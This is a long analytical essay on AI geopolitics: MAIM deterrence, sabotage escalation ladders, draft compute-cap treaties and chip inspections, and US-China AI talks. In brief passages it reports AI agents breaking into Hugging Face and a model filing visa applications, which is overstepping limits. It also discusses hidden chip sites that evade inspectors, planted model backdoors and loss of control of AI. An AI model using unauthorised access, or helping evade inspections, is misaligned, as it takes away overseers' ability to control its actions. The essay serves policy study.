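For example, suppose half of all possible US governments are cautious and would back down 90% of the time, while the other half are hawkish and would back down 30% of the time. They would still back down 60% of the time on average. If China can tell the two types apart, it might attack in 80% of the cautious cases and 40% of the hawkish ones, which also averages 60%. The United States would then back down in 70% of the cases where China attacks, and the overall result would rise to 29%.

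The connection could also run the other way. If both governments believed that superintelligence would decide everything, China would be more willing to attack and the United States less willing to back down. Suppose the stakes look highest in half of all cases, and in those cases China attacks 80% of the time and the United States backs down 40% of the time. In the other half, China attacks 40% of the time and the United States backs down 80% of the time. The result then falls to 22%. On numbers like these, the links between the premises matter less than the probabilities Delaney chose for them, which are one researcher's judgement.

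### Does China expect to lose everything?

The fear depends on a decisive strategic advantage being possible, or at least on Beijing believing it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with such an advantage could replace the system of independent states with a hierarchy. The paper also quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Chinese officials can read too.

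Nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. Delaney, like James Fearon, thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. An attacker might try to jam missile launchers with swarms of tiny explosive drones, but it would probably miss some, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter it. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats MAIM as a leading example of technologists' hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

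A lasting advantage might also be economic. A RAND simulation compares blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Depending on the assumptions, the blocs either draw level or the gap grows until those behind can't close it, because AI speeds up AI research or because widespread use funds more investment. The second route is a problem for MAIM because a country that falls behind when its rival's whole economy uses AI better has no single project to sabotage.

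Delaney's 70% estimate depends partly on China's awareness growing as AI improves. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not see the danger until late. Its refusal of most H200 chips in 2026 is consistent with that scepticism. Protecting domestic chipmakers makes sense in a long industrial contest, but it would be a strange priority for a government that expects superintelligence to decide its future within a few years.

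The United States could also try to reassure other governments that its AI will not threaten their survival, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways to do this. Developers could write respect for foreign sovereignty into the specification that guides a model's behaviour, or use hardware that prevents an AI from having certain abilities. The government could change who may use powerful systems and who must approve their use in war. Delaney expects such promises to help only a little, because a country with a decisive advantage could break them without being punished. He also notes that even a dominant United States might find crushing China more expensive than trading with it.

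### Red lines, spies and scattered chips

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and that MAIM has nothing like it. AI projects grow gradually. The United States could add a few more chips and run a slightly larger training job each month, and no single increase would justify an attack. Even the usual candidate for a red line, AI systems that do most of the research needed to improve AI, would arrive gradually.

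MAIM's defenders reply that deterrence can work without a bright line. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls the nuclear comparison loose and says its argument stands without it. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO member shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would ever shoot. A state can also show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and stopping to talk.

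That answers part of the objection, but ambiguity works in the air partly because both sides can watch the same aircraft. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a threat against AI instead needs a level of progress that outsiders can detect and that comes early enough for an attack to prevent smarter-than-human AI. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a moratorium on frontier development, backed by force if necessary.) If the dangerous step is a new algorithm on existing chips, a rival might learn of it too late for an attack to help.

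Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to learn about rival projects by spying on them, which is realistic because the developers' security is weak. Delaney expects progress over months or years, slow enough for China to notice. But a spy who can report what a model does today may not know what its successor will do, and the decision to attack would depend on that.

Even if China saw the danger in time, it would need to cause a long delay, and compute is hard to disable for long. An attack that took one data centre offline for a week would fall far short of Delaney's six months. The United States could also train models across many sites or in hardened bunkers. Delaney replies that compute currently sits in a few large, fragile places, and that moving it underground would take time and money, which might let China catch up. Saboteurs could also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to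 have done so, and leave the US military afraid to use it.

The attacks that could cause a long delay are also the most dangerous. Delaney's escalation ladder goes further than the original, from assassinating researchers to missile strikes and then to a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics and power grids across the continent and could set AI development back by years. China's long-range missiles apparently can't deliver a conventional strike that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear, so even a limited strike on a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear war. Cyberattacks and deniable sabotage are much more likely, but less likely to cause a six-month delay. Delaney's 60% estimate for serious attacks therefore seems too high unless the United States and China are already fighting, for example over Taiwan.

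Analysts at RAND worry that threats of attack could destabilize an AI race. The game models in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* become less stable when players can strike first, when AGI brings new "wonder weapons" and, more surprisingly, when the players meet repeatedly. Cooperation becomes possible when the models include shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control. These games are simplified, but the results count against the hope that a threat of attack will calm a race.

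Other critics at RAND have called MAIM unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states will be tempted to sabotage rival projects whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it, and that the right measures can turn that temptation into something more stable. This is a fair defence of planning for sabotage but a weaker defence of encouraging it, because a government that publishes its threats and builds the weapons to carry them out may create new fear.

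### When the laggard attacks

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Alex Amadori and co-authors start from nearly the same assumptions and reach a much grimmer result. They model a world without international coordination, in which access to AI outweighs every other source of national power. Once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, so the superpowers race with heavy state support. The race ends with one state gaining a decisive advantage over everyone, humanity losing control of the AI, or a state that is falling behind attacking and starting a major war.

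The losing state attacks when it can see that waiting will make its position worse. Suppose it values its present position at 1, domination by its rival at 0, and a war that stops the rival's project at 0.2. The expected value of doing nothing is then 1 minus the chance of being dominated. Once the state puts that chance above 80%, doing nothing is worth less than 0.2, and war looks better.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to see into each other's projects because a leader that knows it is being watched will hold back. In Amadori and co-authors' model, however, the rival strikes because it can clearly see the leader's progress. The two accounts differ mainly over what the leader does next. If the leader slows down when its rival objects, the rival's chance of being dominated falls below the point where war makes sense, and an attack is avoided. If the leader carries on, the rival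 only learns when to attack. MAIM therefore needs a leader that is willing to stop, which is Delaney's third premise.

The model's simplicity is also its main weakness. Amadori and co-authors say that a world of fast AI progress should be easier to predict because one factor, AI power, decides almost everything. That follows only if AI power outweighs nuclear weapons, alliances and domestic politics, all of which have restrained states before. Amadori and co-authors are less confident about a world in which AI stops improving before it can automate its own research, but they warn that even this weaker AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power or manipulate whole populations.

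Middle powers fare badly in every scenario. They have little chance of winning the race and can't force a superpower to stop by acting alone. Many would instead ally with one side and hope it wins, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". This works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war along the way. Even then, the ally would have no defence if its patron decided to ignore its sovereignty.

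The model may underrate middle powers. The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage through chip production, although using it would do each of them serious harm. States that host large data centres for a superpower risk becoming targets well before superintelligence exists, as happened to two Gulf states in 2026.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from an intercepted drone damaged a third data centre in Bahrain. The damage caused outages in the region. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which relies on press reports for these events, describes the strikes in the Emirates as deliberate.

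About a month later, Iran warned that it considered several American companies military targets in the Gulf. Its list included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia, as well as traditional arms suppliers such as Boeing. Iran then threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates built for AI. It did not carry out these threats.

The strikes show that a cheap drone can disrupt a very expensive data centre, and that a government at war may treat a commercial data centre as a target. They also weaken one of Delaney's reasons for doubting that China would attack, which is that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI sites are far outside normal state behaviour. Clancy and Naugle expect planners to keep lists of important data centres, as they kept lists of airfields and missile silos during the Cold War.

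However, these strikes are weak evidence about the United States and China. Iran was already at war and had much less to lose from one more attack. It has no nuclear weapons, and it struck buildings in neighbouring states rather than in the United States. A Chinese missile aimed at a data centre in Texas would start a war between two nuclear powers. Iran also seems to have had a different purpose. Nothing in Clancy and Naugle's account suggests that it was trying to prevent superintelligence or that the strikes delayed a frontier model. The strikes temporarily cut off service to Amazon's customers, but MAIM requires an attack that sets back a project even when its owner will spend almost anything to finish it.

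The Gulf case is better evidence about where sabotage might begin. A state that wanted to damage American AI without striking America could attack sites in smaller allied countries, where retaliation is less certain. Such an attack could achieve more as American companies place more frontier computing abroad.

### Is a world of threats the safest path?

If states are going to threaten each other's AI projects, a safety strategy might try either to make those threats safer or to remove the reasons for them. Delaney compares three outcomes: the threats escalate into a nuclear war; they lead to a long joint slowdown, after which the United States and China share the future; or China never attacks and the United States races to superintelligence alone.

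The choice depends on how likely each path is to produce a safe superintelligence and on how much someone values the future that follows. An American might value a safe future led by the United States at 1, a safe future shared with China at 0.8, and a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe at 0. If a slowdown under MAIM gives an 80% chance of a safe shared future, its expected value is 0.64 before counting the risk of war. If a race gives a 50% chance of a safe future led by the United States, its expected value is 0.5. This person should prefer MAIM if its chance of leading to nuclear war is below about 22%. But if they think a race has a 70% chance of producing safe AI, its expected value rises to 0.7, and they should reject MAIM even with no risk of war.

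The disagreement about MAIM is therefore partly about how hard it is to make AI safe. People who think a race would almost certainly end in disaster have reason to accept dangerous threats if doing so gains time. People who expect developers to solve the problem along the way see little benefit in such threats and a serious risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sit between these positions. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, but allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might help prevent one.

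Some RAND analysts would rather make states less vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that conflict over AI becomes less attractive.

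Resilience works against MAIM because sabotage can deter only if AI projects are fragile. Every backup site and hardened building that protects American AI also weakens China's power to stop it. During the Cold War, missiles that could survive an attack made both sides calmer, because neither had to fire first for fear of losing them. A data centre that can survive an attack might reassure its owner in the same way, but it would also take away one of its rival's ways to prevent defeat. Resilience is therefore the better approach if no AI lead will be decisive, since no state then needs the power to stop a rival. If a lead could be decisive, the leading state's resilience might frighten its rival.

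### Securing a laboratory while letting rivals look in

MAIM makes it harder to decide how well to protect model weights, because it relies on rivals being able to monitor and disrupt a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put defence against terrorists and disloyal employees ahead of defence against superpowers. Delaney goes further and lists forgoing the highest of five security levels as a policy for people who prefer MAIM to a race. A rival could then watch the project and, if necessary, disrupt it with a cyberattack. If the laboratory were impossible to hack, the rival would not see its progress until late and might then be able to stop it only with missiles.

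But the access that lets a spy watch a project can also let the spy copy the model. A state that stole a dangerous model's weights could run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Two governments, rather than one, would then need to show restraint.

A developer could keep its weights secure and still show rivals selected facts. Inspectors could check how many chips a site holds and how much power it uses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest that an AI system could examine a developer's code and report only whether it complies with agreed rules. Nobody has shown that two hostile governments would trust such a system, and rivals would still lose the option of a quiet cyberattack. Still, this approach is probably safer than leaving security weak enough for rivals to sabotage the project. Weak security exposes a developer to theft every day, while the option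 of sabotage helps only in a rare crisis, and only if the saboteur judges that crisis correctly.

Sabotage could also make the target more dangerous. An attacker who corrupts training data to make a model less capable may damage its safety training instead, and the developer might not notice. Developers under attack would have reason to work in secret, which would shut out independent researchers. If the attackers killed leading researchers, as Delaney's ladder allows, the dead might include people working on control.

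As with chip controls, a delay helps only if someone uses it for safety research. Attacks that set an American project back by six months would give researchers more time with the models they already have, but the government might use those months to build bunkers and retaliate. This is why Delaney recommends two kinds of research whatever one thinks of MAIM. Alignment research would shorten the pause developers need, and verification research would let rivals confirm a slowdown without breaking in.

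Accidents could also look like attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took days to work out that its own systems were responsible. If similar agents broke into a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Beijing might reasonably conclude that the US government had begun to escalate. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September could let the US government explain, if it had already found out what happened and Beijing believed its account.

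## Could states agree to limit AI and enforce it?

An agreement would set limits on AI in advance and give inspectors a way to check compliance, whereas under mutual threats of sabotage each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. No governments have negotiated a binding limit on frontier AI, but researchers have drafted several. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), whose four lead authors all work at MIRI.

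They want to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence until researchers know how to control one, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody stopped the rest of the world, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Under the draft, the United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that every other state would eventually join.

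### The limits

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
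| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training compute is about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, and countries could keep running them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit to leave a margin for error and call their numbers guesses.

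A limit on compute alone would become less effective over time, because developers keep finding better methods and each year need only about a third as many operations to reach the same ability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods and faster AI chips, while allowing work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

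Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is normally a bad idea. They point out that American law has automatically treated information about nuclear weapons as secret since 1946, even when a private person discovers it. But the government imposed that rule when most of the knowledge was already inside a secret project. AI researchers, by contrast, have published their methods for years, and thousands of people know how to use them.

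### Counting chips and checking their use

Each member would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site and submit a register of those chips. The member would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

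Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing, not just where they are. They could allow only slow connections between the chips. The owner could then still run a chatbot but couldn't easily train a large model, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors could also compare a site's power use, heat and network traffic with the work its operator has declared, or repeat a sample of declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

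Monitoring might eventually be built into the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing features a capable state couldn't defeat would take two to five years, so inspectors would at first need to be on site all the time. The draft allows them less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Armed forces would probably insist on this restriction, but a rival would trust those sites least.

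The next table compares how easily inspectors could find a hidden site with how quickly the site could break the limit. The first two columns follow Scher and colleagues. The others extend their 16-chip calculation, which assumes each chip runs at half its top speed on eight-bit numbers.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
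| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Probably poor | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | No declaration required | 2 years | 200 years |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips, worth about $30 million at 2025 prices, could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks. But that site would need years to train a model a hundred times larger, and spies and satellites would have a good chance of finding a site big enough to do so in months. The verification plan is fairly convincing against a secret project on that scale, as long as better methods don't make small projects dangerous.

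The draft has a gap for small numbers of chips. Anyone could own sixteen chips without declaring them and use them to exceed the limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks. Someone could illegally improve an open-weight model this way, and the chip register would not reveal it.

A bigger problem is that inspectors would start without knowing how many chips exist. Even 10,000 chips, the lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024, would be enough for a serious secret project if someone gathered them in one place. The draft relies on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find chips that are unaccounted for.

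The draft is also becoming outdated. Its inspectors mainly look for new training, because Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that models were getting closer to improving themselves. If existing models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors would need to monitor what people use them for, which is harder and much more invasive. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make enforcement harder in this way.

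### Outsiders and rule-breakers

Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states that refused to join, and could also stop renting them computing power. This would give countries a practical reason to join, since only members could get new chips. Members would also promise to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against a dangerous project in a non-member state.

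Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage and military force. A dispute process is supposed to make such "Protective Actions" rare. Members could also take these actions against a fellow member that kept breaking the rules. That member's chips would be easier to disable because it had already gathered them at known sites.

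The rules would be much harder to enforce against the two leading powers, the United States and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that approves inspections of suspected sites and acts only by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. To check on each other, the United States and China would have to rely on their own spies and satellites, and on the inspectors they had already placed at each other's declared sites.

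MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for force as a last resort in Time magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just asked developers for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and for states to track every AI chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

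He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. He believed that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone, which would be worse than even a nuclear war. Some critics read the article as proposing nuclear strikes, but it did not.

Critics object that such strikes could start that war. Yudkowsky answers, in later posts and in the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, that states should announce the rule in advance, apply it to everyone and use force only after diplomacy fails. Any government could then avoid a strike by not building the data centre, and one that understood the danger would not want to build it. This would work only if the other government believed both the threat and the reason given for it. A government that thought AI was an ordinary technology would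 see a strike as an attack on its economy.

Even someone who shares some of Yudkowsky's fear might oppose a particular strike. Suppose a data centre adds 1% to the risk of extinction, an air strike has a 50% chance of removing that risk, and a nuclear war would be a tenth as bad as extinction. The strike would then be worth the danger only if its chance of starting a nuclear war were below 5%. The chance might be that low for a strike on a small state without powerful allies, but few people would confidently say the same of a strike on China, Russia or the United States.

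A second objection concerns legitimacy. Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a country that never signed the agreement has not accepted its limits. Yudkowsky replies that every law ultimately rests on force and that it is more honest to say so. He also distinguishes predictable force by states from violence by individuals, which he rejects. His argument about law explains why an agreement needs enforcement, but not who gave its members authority over countries that did not sign. Security Council approval would help, though each of the five permanent members could veto action against itself.

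Strong states could also abuse the rule by calling a rival's ordinary data centre a threat to humanity. Yudkowsky would guard against this by exempting nobody, so a state that enforced the ban would have to obey it too. This would remove one motive for abuse, since no enforcer could openly build the banned system, but a powerful state could still exaggerate the evidence against an enemy. Independent inspectors who published their findings would make that harder, but Scher and colleagues would instead give the final say to the United States and China.

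### What nuclear control can teach

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. The treaty now has 191 members, and IAEA inspectors monitor more than 700 declared sites using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

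The MIRI draft proposes a similar bargain, but with supervision of chips instead of reactors. It is fairer in one respect, because the two leading powers would face the same training limits as everyone else. But each country could keep using the models it had when the agreement began, and the best of those are American. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of the plan, whereas Beijing might think the plan would make that lead permanent.

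A similar suspicion helped defeat the first attempt at nuclear control. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it for that reason. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They expect no comparable AI agreement until the great powers agree on what stability would mean.

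Another study in the review, by Zaidi and Dafoe, gives more reason for hope. Between 1944 and 1951, the atomic bomb led leaders to seriously discuss proposals that would normally have sounded naive. A shock from AI could create a similar opportunity, and governments could use it better if they had a tested verification plan ready.

Nuclear inspectors also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. They visited the sites Iraq had declared while it ran the programme elsewhere, and they uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then gave the IAEA more power to look for undeclared material. An AI inspectorate would need that power from the start, because the work at a secret data centre might take only months.

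Military strikes on nuclear sites have had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, although Iraq belonged to the NPT and inspectors had visited the site. The Security Council condemned the attack, and Iraq moved its weapons work into secret facilities. In 2007, Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor, and no war followed. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who then lost track of its enriched uranium. A strike can therefore destroy a facility but end the inspections that would reveal the next one. The problem is worse for AI, because a developer can copy its model weights to another country before a strike.

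Inspectors also have an easier job with uranium than with chips. Enriching uranium leaves physical traces, and power reactors can run on less enriched uranium than a bomb usually needs. But the same AI chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. Hatz lists other differences that critics raise, including the leading role of private companies and disagreement about how serious the danger is. She thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

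The two regimes also differ in how many failures they can tolerate. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons, and the NPT survived. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, an AI agreement could not survive one such failure. If he is wrong, an agreement that delayed most dangerous projects would still be useful, and states could accept weaker enforcement that carried less risk of war.

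### The US–China talks

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September 2026. At the White House that day, Xi Jinping urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026). Besides the regular talks and the incident channel, the visit produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries.

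Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. He told reporters that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that he did not want to open its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader who believes his country has a long lead has little reason to accept the MIRI limits, which would stop that country's companies first.

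Before the leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without such rules, a warning about an escaped model could reach an office with no authority to act on it.

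Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should be involved in major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human has to do. Counting chips would not help monitor compliance, because a command system looks the same from outside whether an officer studies its advice or simply approves it.

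The next day Trump went further, telling reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but reports that he gave no details or timetable. The Chinese account was more cautious. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi repeats his call for human control of AI but does not mention joint guardrails.

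Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. That position could allow a narrow bilateral deal but not a worldwide inspectorate. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

These steps resemble the transparency and confidence-building measures that begin the gradual path Scher and colleagues recommend. Neither government has yet accepted a limit on training, a chip register or a foreign inspector. The Miami meeting would make useful progress if it named the people who will run the incident channel and set a date for a joint exercise.

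### Developers ask for a slower pace

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. In 2026, similar appeals came from inside the companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

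Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. But on 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM with two co-authors, published an essay warning that people might not keep control of superintelligence. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", VOA reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

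NDTV reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Resigning involves a personal sacrifice, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than an executive's essay, but it doesn't show how many colleagues agree.

Pacing is a much smaller request than the MIRI ban. Companies could, for example, agree to cap the yearly increase in training compute, and inspectors would need to check only the largest data centres, which are the easiest to find. But competitors who agree to limit their output may break competition law, so a government would have to permit the agreement as well as enforce it. The executives' promise to admit evaluators is easier to keep, since no company has to wait for its rivals, and it would give inspectors practice they could use under a later agreement.

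### What middle powers could add

The MIRI draft lets the council consult other states and add members, but its first two members would control the budget and appoint the head of the technical body. Hatz notes that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint many countries already make about nuclear control. Middle powers would therefore have good reason to ask for real influence before joining.

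Some states could bargain for what they want because the agreement could not track new chips without them. These include the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, and South Korea, whose companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's legal status makes it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty alongside China, but it already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same kind of arrangement for its chip factories.

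Countries that host foreign data centres could require inspections as a condition of building there. This leverage may shrink, because Trump announced on 20 November that he would penalise American companies that build data centres abroad. States with technical skill but no frontier developer could supply inspectors, whom the United States and China might both accept more readily than each other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of that skill, but its close work with the American government might make China less willing to accept its inspectors.

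Middle powers can also start the process before the great powers are ready. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, ten years before the NPT opened for signature. In 1976, Sweden initiated an international group of scientists to work out how to detect underground nuclear tests, two decades before states signed a complete test ban. A similar group could begin testing AI verification methods now in its members' own data centres, without waiting for permission from the United States or China.

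## Should safety researchers concern themselves with state power?

Any agreement to limit AI would need scientists who can design inspections and explain to officials why the inspections are worth the trouble. Some critics think AI safety researchers are badly prepared for this because they have planned as though governments hardly mattered. Others answer that researchers already think about governments a lot, or that working more closely with governments would do harm.

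### The charge of neglect

In July 2026, testdrivenzen, in *AI researchers don't understand the state*, accused people who think about AI for a living of treating its future as a game between companies, with governments as "part of the scenery". (The essay carries only that online handle, so its author's identity is unconfirmed.) Many researchers join the company they consider most responsible, hoping to help it win or to have influence inside it when it matters. According to testdrivenzen, that plan fails for these reasons:

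1. The winning company would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly. Otherwise, someone could release a misaligned AI a month later and kill everyone.
2. Stopping everyone means gaining control of every government.
3. Governments won't let a company do that.

A pivotal act is an action by the first holder of very powerful AI that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. In a 2022 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used the example to show how much power an adequate act would take, and didn't recommend it as a plan.

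Alex Amadori makes a fuller version of the argument in *The Three Filters*. He works for ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines a careful company that leads the field and has nearly solved alignment. Its government takes over the project before it is finished, probably as a secret military programme. Officials question the staff just long enough to learn how to use the code and hardware, then throw them out. In a milder version, the company still formally exists, but its chief executive has lost control and soldiers watch the researchers work. If the government doesn't act in time, a foreign state steals the technology. Amadori concludes that power inside an AI company is meaningless.

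In a comment praising that essay, Max Winga complained that far too much writing on superintelligence assumes "uninformed, irrational, & neutered versions of state actors". Winga also works for ControlAI, so his praise isn't independent support, though he says nobody asked him for it.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, makes a related criticism of voluntary pauses. Some safety plans have developers stop when tests reveal a dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking. But armed forces want that ability, so a test result meant to trigger a pause could give a general a reason to continue. A promise to pause doesn't change this incentive, and the paper argues that states would break such promises unless threatened with force.

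### Does the argument work?

One safe AI might not be enough. If five other developers each had a 5% chance per year of releasing an AI that causes a global catastrophe, and these chances were independent, the world would have only about an 8% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten years. But the leader's safe AI could help defend everyone else. If it prevented nine in ten of those catastrophes, that chance would rise to 78%. The first step therefore depends on how well a safe AI can defend against an unsafe one, which nobody knows.

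Even if someone has to stop the other developers, governments could do it together, as Amadori wants, rather than leaving it to the winning company. This weakens the first step as an argument about companies, but it supports the wider complaint that safety plans need to include states.

The second step is too strong as stated, because a company could in principle destroy chips without governing anyone, or persuade governments to act. However, if a nuclear-armed state refused to stop, someone would have to overpower it and keep it from starting again. A pivotal act against the will of the major powers therefore requires something close to control over them.

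Planning such an act also does harm long before anyone can carry it out. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a company that intends to shut down everyone else's projects by force will lose the trust of its own staff and of other developers, and so make the race worse. Governments would have the same reason to distrust the company, and they would have the power to seize it before it could act.

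The third step depends on timing. The June order against Fable showed that the US government can remove a model from the market in an evening. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine* treats that episode as part of a new contest between governments and private companies for control of frontier AI. But a government has to win the contest before a superintelligence exists. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* gives the example of an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who runs the first superintelligence project and decides to seize power. Whoever controls the system can defeat any opposition, including the president.

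Officials would therefore have to recognise that a model is dangerous when it might exist only inside a company. They might fail to, since even the State Department learned about an Anthropic model's visa applications only when Anthropic reported them.

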